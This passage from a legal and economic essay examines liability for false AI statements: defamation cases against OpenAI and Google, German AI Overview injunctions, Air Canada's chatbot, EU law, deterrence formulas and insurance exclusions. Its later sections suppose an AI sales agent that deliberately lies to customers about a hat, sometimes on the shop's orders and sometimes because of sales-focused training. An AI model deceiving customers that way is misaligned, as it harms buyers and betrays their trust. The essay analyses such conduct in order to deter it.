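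In Walters v. OpenAI, a journalist called Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that, after several attempts, ChatGPT falsely claimed the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out that the claim was false within an hour and a half. Walters sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court granted the company summary judgment, meaning it decided the case on the evidence without a trial.

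In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), filmmaker and activist Robert Starbuck lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI products made about him between August and October 2025. They include an invented criminal record and accusations of sexual assault and of abusing an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. The court refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026, but it has not found Google liable. It accepted Starbuck's account only to decide whether the case could continue.

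The third case began with a Google search for a German publisher's online shop. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam", and the AI Overview, a summary that appears with the search results, then answered that the business was known for dubious practices. The AI had wrongly linked the publisher and a subsidiary to unrelated companies. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the claims.

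| | Walters (Georgia) | Starbuck (Delaware) | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Summary judgment, after evidence | Motion to dismiss, before evidence | Preliminary injunction |
| Warnings and chances to check | Counted in OpenAI's favour | Left until there is evidence | No defence |
| Fault | No negligence or actual malice | Allegations of actual malice are enough to continue | Not needed for an injunction |
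| Harm | Plaintiff conceded he had none | Alleged emotional distress is enough to continue | No financial loss needed |
| Result | OpenAI won | Case continues | Google had to stop, and later settled |

### Whose statement it is

Under German case law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages has to act once somebody points out an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned in 2018 that search engines are essential for making sense of the internet, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten their existence.

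The Munich court gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently. The overviews answered in their own words, under their own headings, and advised readers on what to do about the supposed scam. They also made claims that none of the linked pages made. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about another company, didn't mention the publishers. Google controls the algorithm and can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them. Users can also navigate the web without overviews. And if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since no website had made these accusations.

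The court therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements, so Google couldn't use the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's content.

A court in Aachen adopted this reasoning on 24 September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. When people searched for why a local doctor had left his job, Google's AI Mode generated a detailed story. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* reports that, in the story, the doctor harassed his secretary on a business trip and received a suspended sentence for sexual assault. The criminal case was real, but the defendant was someone else. The court issued its order without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

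A Berlin court had taken the opposite view in early June. A perfume company objected to overviews that named its brands next to links to cheaper imitations, and the court described the overviews as a new format for search results. The rulings may conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin summary accurately repeated what other sites said, while the Munich and Aachen answers contained accusations that no source had made. No higher court has settled the matter. Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling, but the case was settled first, as Search Engine Journal reports, citing the news site The Decoder.

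In the United States, the same question arises under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that this doesn't cover a company's own AI output. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and a company is at least partly responsible for an accusation that its program assembles from text containing no such accusation. Like the Munich court, Volokh also points out that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

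The argument for immunity under Section 230 is that a language model only recombines what other people wrote in response to a user's prompt, so it is a neutral tool, like a search engine that automatically extracts a snippet from a page. This is plausible when a system accurately summarises a defamatory article. It is much weaker when the accusation appears nowhere in the sources, because Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. Neither American ruling settles the question. The Georgia court decided Walters on other grounds, and Google's motion in Starbuck rested on publication, actual malice and damages.

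Two suits from June 2026 fall between those extremes. Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X because their AI systems reported, in effect, that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of fraud in selling crypto tokens. A federal court ruled against him for failing to register the sale but did not decide the fraud allegations, and he settled without admitting anything. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counts these as the eighth and ninth such claims in US courts and notes that similar complaints about overstated summaries are common in libel suits against newspapers. If a court applied Section 230 sentence by sentence, the companies might have a defence for repeating the SEC's allegations, but probably not for adding a fraud ruling that no court made.

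In all of these cases, the company that developed the system also offered it to the public, so no court had to divide responsibility between a developer and a principal like the hat shop.

### Whether a reader would take it as fact

The Georgia court asked whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken ChatGPT's output as a statement of fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes much of the ruling. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", had seen repeated warnings about mistakes, and was using a version whose data ended before the lawsuit began. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have believed the accusation without checking it. It also held that because Riehl didn't in fact believe the accusation, the output had no defamatory meaning as a matter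 of law.

The ruling probably doesn't make disclaimers alone enough to defeat liability, though Goldman's blog remarks that if they are enough, there is no point in bringing this kind of suit. Besides having seen the warnings, Riehl was a board member of the foundation and was already familiar with the lawsuit. Somebody who asked ChatGPT about a stranger would have much less reason to doubt the answer.

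In Delaware, Google has relied on Walters and on its own disclaimers, so far without success. The court noted that a plaintiff there has to show only that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, not that anybody believed it. It declined to consider the disclaimers until there is evidence of what they said, how prominent they were and whether people who asked about Starbuck saw them.

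In Munich, Google argued that users could check the linked pages and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is usually liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, where many people read only the headline. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to investigate. The court added that overviews would be far less useful if everybody had to check all the links.

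In the same judgment, the court held that an implied claim is unlawful only if it is factual and the reader can hardly avoid inferring it. The publishers wanted to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way, but that claim did not appear in the overviews. At most, readers might have inferred it. A similar rule for sales talk would probably let the shop's agent say that a hat is popular with lifeguards, though consumer law is often stricter about misleading impressions.

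If the aim is to make falsehoods unprofitable, Munich has the better rule for general warnings. The hat shop's customers can't tell from a notice that "AI can make mistakes" which statement to doubt. If that one line were a complete defence, it would reduce F in the deterrence condition to zero for everything the agent said. But a specific warning, such as the agent saying that it has no test results for this hat, gives customers a real reason to treat its estimate as a guess.

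### What counts as fault, and what a complaint changes

In American defamation law, a private person often needs to prove only negligence, which means that the speaker failed to take reasonable care, but a public figure has to prove actual malice. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite.

Walters failed on both. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The Georgia court answered that this would amount to strict liability, making a developer pay for every error however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, which he needed to prove negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to avoid such errors were industry-leading, and nobody contradicted him.

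A truthfulness standard could help future plaintiffs even without a new law. They could use benchmark systems from the same period to show that a competent system would have recognised the claim as false, the kind of evidence Walters lacked. Courts looking for an industry standard currently have to find it in what the big companies do. Goldman expects on his blog that OpenAI will meet that standard every time because the company more or less sets it, while smaller companies may struggle. An independent standard would remove OpenAI's advantage. In California, an audit under SB 813 could already be relevant evidence.

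Actual malice is harder to apply to AI because it depends on what the people responsible for a publication knew, and usually nobody at the company has read the statement before the user does. Volokh argues that a company could still be liable under this standard if somebody tells it that its software keeps making a specific false statement and the company doesn't take prompt, reasonable steps to stop it. He also thinks that private individuals could recover proven damages for negligent design.

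Starbuck's case will test the argument about complaints. He first complained publicly to Google in December 2023, and an employee wrote to him the same day. She resigned two months later, telling him she had tried and failed to help. He then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in the suit date from 14 August or later. The court, which hasn't seen the letters, held only that they might have identified the same falsehoods, and that the people responsible might have known and done nothing.

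To survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, a claim only has to be conceivable, which is a very low bar. The court even let Starbuck rely on a statement by Google's AI that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. That statement is poor evidence, because he accuses the same system of constantly making things up, but a judge can't weigh evidence at this stage. The Georgia court also refused to dismiss Walters's suit in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024), but he lost about sixteen months later.

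German courts can order somebody to stop without finding fault, but complaints have mattered there too. The Munich publishers complained on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. Three weeks after the first complaint, Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, a search still produced a similar overview. The court said that Google might only have to check an overview after a complaint, but it didn't have to decide this because Google had received one.

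A Hamburg court had gone further in this direction in September 2025, in a case about invented customer criticism of a business. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), the court attributed the overview to Google but didn't make the company liable for every error. Google has to respond once the victim gives concrete proof that the statement is false. In the Aachen case, Google received the doctor's detailed explanation in late August and said in mid-September that it would do nothing.

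If liability begins only with a complaint, the company isn't liable for anything the system said earlier, though it seems fair to give a company a chance to correct an error it couldn't have known about. The rule also depends on victims finding out, and the doctor knew about the story only because a colleague told him. A buyer who believes what the shop's agent says about the hat has no reason to complain. Corrections are also difficult because a system can repeat the same accusation in new words. Starbuck's list includes four statements that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol.

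### What harm a victim has to show

Walters said under oath that he had suffered no actual damages. He also couldn't recover punitive damages, which punish the speaker rather than compensate the victim, because he had never asked for a retraction. Even a clear finding of negligence would therefore have been worth little to him.

Google argued that Starbuck's claim should fail because the law of Tennessee, where he lives, doesn't let courts presume damage to a reputation. The Delaware court found that emotional distress is enough under Tennessee law. Starbuck says he has received death threats and fears that somebody will attack him or his family over crimes he didn't commit.

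He also has to prove that other people received the statements. Google's AI told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, but that number is suspiciously exact and he will need better evidence for it. Two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them, and his own lawyer acknowledged that they would probably have to be identified and questioned. Unlike a newspaper article, which anyone can read, a chatbot's answer may exist only in the user's account and the company's logs. If the company deletes its logs, p falls, which is one reason a standard should require companies to keep them.

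Businesses may find it easier to quantify their losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. Signed contracts and cancellation messages would be much firmer evidence of harm than Walters had.

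The Munich publishers didn't have to prove any financial loss, and for several of the accusations they didn't have to prove falsity either. When a factual claim seriously damages a reputation, German law makes the speaker show that it is true, and the court held that anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. One claim, that the publishers worked with a certain debt-collection firm, wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The publishers offered no evidence against that claim and lost on that point.

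### What a court can order

The injunction bans the specific claims as they appeared in the two overviews. For each violation, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of its managers for up to six months. By the time of the ruling, the overviews had changed, and a new one warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The court still issued the injunction because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims came back, and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce them again.

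The first falsehood cost Google 80% of the court fees and of both sides' legal costs. Google would be fined only if it repeated the falsehood, and the fine would go to the state. This creates a strong incentive to remove a known falsehood but a weak one to prevent new ones. A company could decide it's cheaper to wait for complaints than to check its system's statements in advance.

American courts can award damages for harm already done, which gives companies more reason to be careful beforehand. Volokh expects a temporary injunction like the one in Munich to be harder to get in the United States, though not impossible. Many cases will also end in private settlements. Starbuck settled a similar suit against Meta in August 2025 and then advised the company on AI bias. A settlement costs the company something, but it produces no ruling from which other companies could learn what they would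 have to pay.

### When the falsehood injures the user

The closest case to the hat shop's is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). The airline's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, and the argument that the customer should have checked another page of the website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it carelessly gave him false information that he reasonably relied on. He won C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

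A user in China lost a partly similar case in the Hangzhou Internet Court, whose ruling became public in early 2026. A chatbot had given the user false information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that an AI system can't make a binding promise by itself and that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company. It treated the chatbot as a service, so the company was liable only if it had been at fault. The court found that the company had taken reasonable precautions, including warnings, and that the user had shown no actual loss.

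The hat shop looks much more like Air Canada. It is selling its own product, it can find out what the product does, and customers reasonably expect it to know. A general-purpose chatbot has to answer questions on every subject, and its developer may have no special knowledge of any of them. This suggests that the principal should answer to the customer for what its agent says about its own goods and policies, and can try to recover the money from the developer if the system was faulty. But Moffatt is a small-claims tribunal decision that doesn't bind other courts, and few buyers would sue over $40.

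Public authorities can act without a customer suing first. The US Federal Trade Commission has used Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, against companies that exaggerate how accurate their AI is. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, and in 2025 the Commission alleged that the true figure for general text was 53%. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its software made fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 outputs. Both cases concerned the company's claims about its system rather than the system's own outputs.

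### What European statutes add

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

But the directive will probably cover few false statements. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss. Neither a customer who overpaid by $40 nor a business whose reputation was damaged would get anything. Its preamble also says that information is not a product.

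In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that false advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product under the old product liability directive. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's medical advice. An injured patient could reply that the software itself is the product, and that giving dangerous advice makes it defective. The patient's argument seems stronger when a company sells the system for medical use, because users then rely on it much as they would on a medical instrument. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new rules.

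The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so victims whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive still depend on national law and usually have to prove fault.

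False AI statements about people can also breach data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and fines for the most serious breaches can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT said that he had murdered two of his children, mixing the invention with true details about his family. Such complaints don't require proof of financial loss. But the GDPR protects only individuals, so the Munich court held that the publishers couldn't use it. The court found that the EU's AI Act didn't help them either, since at most it would let them complain to a supervisory authority.

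### Which falsehoods carry a price

| Falsehood | Legal price today |
|---|---|
| A damaging claim about a named person or business, repeated after a complaint | An injunction and possible fines in Germany; possible damages in the US |
| The same claim before any complaint | Legal costs at most in Germany; damages in the US only with proof of fault |
| A seller's agent misdescribes its goods or policies | Small compensation if the customer sues; possible action by a consumer authority |
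| False advice that causes physical injury | Compensation if the victim can prove fault, or can convince a court that the software was defective |
| A company exaggerates its system's accuracy | Action by a consumer authority |
| A false statement about history, science or politics that injures nobody in particular | Usually none |

The hat claim is in the third row, where the law is fairly clear but hardly anybody has a reason to use it. In the last row, nobody has a claim, even though the system may have stated a negligent falsehood by any reasonable standard. If a chatbot gives a million students the wrong cause of a war, for example, no student has lost anything that a court could measure. The dead usually can't sue for defamation, and most consumer law concerns trade.

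### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be trivial, but they argue that together such errors can degrade shared knowledge over time. They find that European law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, and only in particular sectors. They propose a general duty for developers of language models to reduce careless speech, with open and democratic processes to align the systems more closely with the truth.

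They draw partly on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The court held Google responsible for autocomplete suggestions that linked a businessman to fraud, but only once Google knew of the violation. The Munich court considered the same ruling and found that AI Overviews go further than autocomplete because they answer questions rather than suggest them. Its judgment therefore supports part of the proposal, but only for statements that damage someone's reputation.

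One objection, which defeated Walters, is that nobody could afford to run a language model if developers had to pay for every error. Google made a similar claim about AI in search at the Munich hearing, but the court noted that Google offered nothing to support it. The objection is strong against strict liability for each false sentence, but much weaker against a duty to take reasonable steps, such as testing the system and correcting known errors, because a careful developer can fulfil that duty even if some errors remain.

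Enforcement is harder because careless speech spreads its harm across so many people that no individual has much reason to sue. A public body would therefore have to bring the cases, and it would need to decide what is true in history and politics, where its judgments are easiest to dispute and constitutional protection of speech is likely to be strongest. A legislature, like a certifier, could begin with claims about products, prices and policies. For those claims, a regulator could act on a sample of logged conversations instead of waiting for somebody to sue.

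## Setting penalties so that lying does not pay

A regulator that finds the hat claim in the shop's logs has to decide how much the shop should pay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the lie earns $40, loses the shop no future business and has a 2% chance of being discovered. The penalty must then exceed $40/0.02, or $2,000 per lie. If the chance rises to 20%, a penalty above $200 is enough.

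Some cheap measures could raise the chance of detection. A log that the shop can't edit preserves the evidence, and a complaint button in the chat could send the conversation to an adjudicator. Neither helps much if customers suspect nothing. Even those who are suspicious would rarely pay a laboratory $300 to test a hat. But if the adjudicator offered $2,000 to the first person who proved a product claim false, the test would be worth paying for if someone thought they had at least a 15% chance of winning the bounty. Bounties also attract weak complaints, and some people would try to trick the agent into saying something false, so the adjudicator should pay only for claims that the agent also made to ordinary customers.

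A log is especially useful when an agent repeats a lie. If each of 100 customers has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. An adjudicator can then search the log and penalise all 100 lies, and a penalty of a little over $46 per lie is enough to make them unprofitable. But the chances may not be independent. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, so if one customer misses the lie, the others probably will too, and the chance that anyone exposes it may be little more than 2%.

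*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) shows that, in the simplest economic model, the cheapest way to deter an offence is to combine a low chance of detection with a high fine, because detection costs money. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both have an expected cost of $1,000, but the authority spends less on detection in the second case. The argument fails if offenders can't pay the larger fine. It also leaves out the choice between a small offence and a large one. If every falsehood brings the maximum fine, a shop that intends to exaggerate anyway has no reason to exaggerate only slightly.

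### What mistakes cost honest sellers

Adjudicators will sometimes penalise true statements. If the chance of this is w, a truthful seller expects to pay w × F per statement, and lying adds only (p − w) × F to that. Without lost business, the deterrence condition becomes

F > g / (p − w)

If p is 2% and w is 0.5%, the penalty must exceed $40/(0.02 − 0.005), or about $2,667. A truthful seller would then lose about $13 per statement on average, which could be more than it earns on a hat.

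| Chance of penalty for a lie | Chance of penalty for a true statement | Minimum penalty | Truthful seller's expected loss per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | $2,000 | $0 |
| 2% | 0.25% | $2,286 | $5.71 |
| 2% | 0.5% | $2,667 | $13.33 |
| 2% | 1% | $4,000 | $40.00 |
| 20% | 0.5% | $205 | $1.03 |
| 20% | 5% | $267 | $13.33 |

The truthful seller's loss depends on the ratio of w to p. In the last row, the adjudicator catches ten times as many lies as in the third row but also penalises ten times as many true statements, so truthful sellers lose just as much even though the fine is nine tenths lower.

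Raising the fine makes truthful sellers worse off. At $5,333, twice the minimum in the third row, a truthful seller would lose about $27 per statement. More accurate rulings both help truthful sellers and deter liars. Suppose a second reviewer overturns 80% of the wrongful penalties but also mistakenly overturns 10% of the deserved ones. Then p falls to 1.8% and w to 0.1%, so the minimum penalty drops to $2,353 and the truthful seller's expected loss to $2.35. More liars escape punishment, but a smaller fine is enough to deter lying because the gap between p and w has widened. If adjudicators penalised true and false statements equally often, no fine would deter anyone from lying.

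Polinsky and Shavell find that failing to punish offenders and punishing innocent people both weaken deterrence. Wrongful penalties also discourage useful activities and can lead people to take excessive precautions.

### Multiplying the damages

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages to compensation only when the offender had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total payment should then be the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. If the lie about the hat does $50 of harm (the $40 overpayment plus an average of $10 for sunburn) and the chance of having to pay is 2%, the total should be $2,500.

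This rule bases the penalty on the harm, whereas the deterrence condition bases it on the gain. Economists usually want to prevent an activity only if it does more harm than good, since a factory may be worth running despite some pollution. The lie about the hat mostly moves $40 from the customer to the shop, so a penalty based on the full harm also removes the gain. But if a court could measure only $10 of harm, the rule would set a penalty of $500. The shop's expected cost would then be $10, less than its $40 gain, and it would carry on lying. Polinsky and Shavell mention removing illicit gains as a separate reason for punitive damages. A penalty for lies should therefore be based on the harm or the gain, whichever is larger.

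The chance of punishment usually falls as behaviour improves, so the effect of a multiplier depends on whether the court calculates it for each case or uses an average, as *Deterrence and Damages* points out. Suppose a bold lie earns a seller $40 and has a 4% chance of detection, while a milder one earns $20 and has a 1% chance. If the court calculates each multiplier separately, the penalty needed to cancel the gain is $1,000 for the bold lie and $2,000 for the milder one, which would be hard to explain to the public. If it multiplies both gains by 50 instead, the expected penalty is $80 for the bold lie but only $10 for the milder one, so sellers would switch to mild exaggerations.

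Courts seldom know the chance that a false statement will be detected. A regulator can set a minimum by auditing a random sample of statements. If it checks one product claim in 50 and its tests are reliable, the chance of detecting a false one is at least 2%, whether the claim is bold or mild. It can then use the same penalty multiplier of 50 for every false claim.

### Why refunds are not enough

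If courts award only compensation for proven harm, the shop keeps most of its profit. Suppose its agent misleads 10,000 customers, 2% of them find out, and one in ten of those asks for the $40 back. The shop gains $400,000 and pays $800. Even if everyone who found out made a claim, it would pay only $8,000. As Evans and colleagues note, a standard based on harm can miss people who never realise they were deceived.

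The law can penalise the false statement itself instead of the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell compare the two approaches using a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A $10 million penalty after a rupture and a $1 million penalty for using the tank deter equally well, if the authority always detects the problem. But the owner may be able to pay only the smaller penalty. Similarly, suppose a small shop's agent falsely says that a hat contains no latex, and one buyer in 1,000 has an allergic reaction that costs $500,000. The shop couldn't pay $500,000 after a reaction, but it might be able to pay $500 for each false statement. However, the regulator would have to estimate the risk in advance, which is often harder than measuring an injury.

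### Negligence, strict liability and the number of statements

A developer pays for the harm caused by any falsehood under strict liability, but only for harm caused by careless falsehoods under negligence. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that either rule can make people take the right amount of care, but that the rules have different effects on how much people engage in an activity.

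For an AI system, care might mean checking facts before answering, and the amount of activity is the number of statements it makes. Suppose each falsehood does $10 of harm, and a check costs 2 cents per statement and cuts the chance of a falsehood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Checking is worth the cost because it reduces the expected harm per statement from 10 cents to 1 cent. If courts catch every falsehood, or raise damages to make up for those they miss, a developer will check under either negligence or strict liability. It will pay 2 cents per statement under negligence and 3 cents under strict liability, because only strict liability makes it liable for the remaining errors.

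A statement that earns the developer 2.5 cents is therefore profitable under negligence but not under strict liability. In Shavell's model, negligence gives the wrong result, because the statement costs society 3 cents. But the model assumes that the developer receives the whole benefit of its activity. If the statement answers a medical question and is worth another 5 cents to the user, society loses a useful answer under strict liability.

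Strict liability has an advantage over negligence when courts can't see what a developer does. A court can't find a driver negligent for checking his mirror too rarely if nobody can count the checks, but under strict liability he still has a reason to look. Many choices in training are equally hard for a court to assess. Strict liability also requires less information, because the court only has to measure the harm and doesn't have to decide how much care was appropriate.

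The size of the penalty matters less under a negligence rule. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a $700 precaution would prevent $1,000 of harm, and the chance of detection is 25%. Any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution worthwhile for the company, and a higher fine than necessary does no damage because a careful company never pays it. This helps considerably when nobody knows the chance of detection, but the advantage disappears if adjudicators often misjudge who was careful.

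Strict liability looks better for what a shop's AI agent says about the shop's own goods, prices and refunds, because the shop can check these facts and gets much of the benefit when an extra claim leads to a sale. Negligence looks better for general-purpose assistants, whose users may gain far more from an answer than the developer does.

### Liability or regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability after harm and safety rules beforehand. Liability works better when companies know more about the risks than the regulator does. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth consideration is administrative costs.

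For the hat claim, some of these considerations favour liability and others favour regulation. The shop knows more than a regulator about its stock and sales methods, which favours liability. But customers rarely notice the lie, and a small shop might be unable to compensate thousands of them, which favours regulation. A court spends money only on cases that people bring, whereas a certifier has to test truthful agents too. However, testing a widely used agent once may be cheaper than hearing hundreds of complaints about it.

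*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk appropriately. Regulators know too little about the risk, and liability deters companies less when they can escape lawsuits or can't pay. That is a good reason to use both. A regulator could require every sales agent to keep a log and pass a basic test, while liability covers falsehoods that the test wasn't designed to catch.

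### Dividing the penalty between developer and principal

It may not matter whether the law fines the hat shop or the developer of its agent because, as Polinsky and Shavell explain, two parties with a contract can often pass a fine between them. But this fails if the party fined can't afford to pay. A small shop may also have to accept the developer's standard terms, and neither company can write a useful contract about behaviour it can't observe.

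Suppose the shop instructs its agent to say that the hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light. If the law splits a $2,000 penalty equally, and the developer doesn't pass its half back to the shop, a 2% chance of detection makes the shop's expected cost 2% of $1,000, or $20. The lie earns the shop $40, so it still pays. The shop should therefore face the full penalty, and the developer should face a separate one if a competent system would have refused the instruction. The developer's penalty can be much smaller. If preventing such lies costs the developer 10 cents per conversation, a penalty above $5 makes prevention worthwhile at the same 2% chance of detection.

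A large fine on the shop won't necessarily affect the person who wrote the instruction. Polinsky and Shavell note that punitive damages against corporations often punish shareholders and customers instead of the responsible employees. If the evidence of deliberate deception is strong, there is a case for penalising that person as well as the shop.

Suppose that the shop gave the agent the right laboratory results and told it to be accurate, but the developer had trained it on sales and the agent lied anyway. The developer should pay the penalty because it can correct the fault for all its clients at once. If better sales let the developer charge an extra $2 per conversation and the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty has to exceed $100.

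The shop didn't choose this lie, but if it keeps the $40, it has a reason to prefer agents that lie without being told to. It should therefore have to refund every customer in the log who heard the claim. If it refunded only the 2% who found out, it would still keep an average of $39.20 per lie. If the shop learns that the claim is false and lets the agent repeat it, the adjudicator should treat later lies as if the shop had ordered them.

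Many cases will fall between these two. The shop might set an aggressive sales target without mentioning lies, as in the customer-service tests where private instructions favoured the company's finances. An adjudicator can run the agent with neutral instructions and give the shop's instructions to benchmark systems. If the agent still lies, the developer is at fault. If it stops lying but the benchmark systems lie, the shop is probably to blame. If only this agent lies, and only with the shop's instructions, the developer and the shop both contributed, and each should face a penalty based on its own gain.

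### Companies too poor to pay

A penalty can't deter a company that has no money to pay it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of somebody with $30,000 who faces $100,000 of liability. The extra $70,000 has no effect on his decisions, because he can't lose more than he has. Similarly, the hat shop's owners could take its profits out each month and let the company fail when the penalty arrives.

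When a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, negligence gives it more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose a precaution costs the equivalent of $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5,000 in expected harm, so the company should take it. But a company with only $30,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss without the precaution is $3,000. Under strict liability, taking the precaution would bring its total expected cost to $3,500, including $1,500 in expected liability, so it doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing for the harm, so its total cost is only $2,000. In this example, the precaution becomes worthwhile for the company at $20,000 of assets under negligence, but only at $40,000 under strict liability.

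Poor companies also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that he could otherwise leave to his victims. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to encourage care only if insurers can see how careful their clients are. If they can't, insurance weakens the incentive, because a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one. Minimum asset requirements can also keep poorer companies out of a market even when their business is worthwhile.

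A certificate could give insurers the information they need to set premiums. Suppose the chance of a $100,000 claim in a year is 1% for a certified agent and 5% for an uncertified one. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the premiums would be $1,000 and $5,000. A shop could then save $4,000 a year with a certificate, more than the roughly $3,470 it would cost to check 2,995 statements automatically. The discount would make sense only if certified agents led to fewer claims, so insurers would have a reason to find out which certifiers were reliable.

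Insurance shouldn't protect a shop from the cost of deliberate lies. If the insurer pays the whole penalty and the premium stays the same, F is close to zero for the shop. Under a compulsory policy, the insurer could compensate the customers and then recover the money from a shop that had ordered the lie. Customers would be protected even if the shop had no assets and the insurer could recover little from it.

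### What insurers have done

Insurers have been both taking on AI risks and trying to exclude them. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, but adds that AIG had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately. Berkley's very broad exclusion applies to any use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

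In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what they cover:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
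- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

If the hat shop's general liability policy included CG 40 47, it might no longer cover a claim for sunburn caused by the agent's false statement. It probably never covered the $40 overpayment, which isn't an injury or property damage.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion, so this number doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. It also cites an estimate by the broker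 Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that don't mention AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so.

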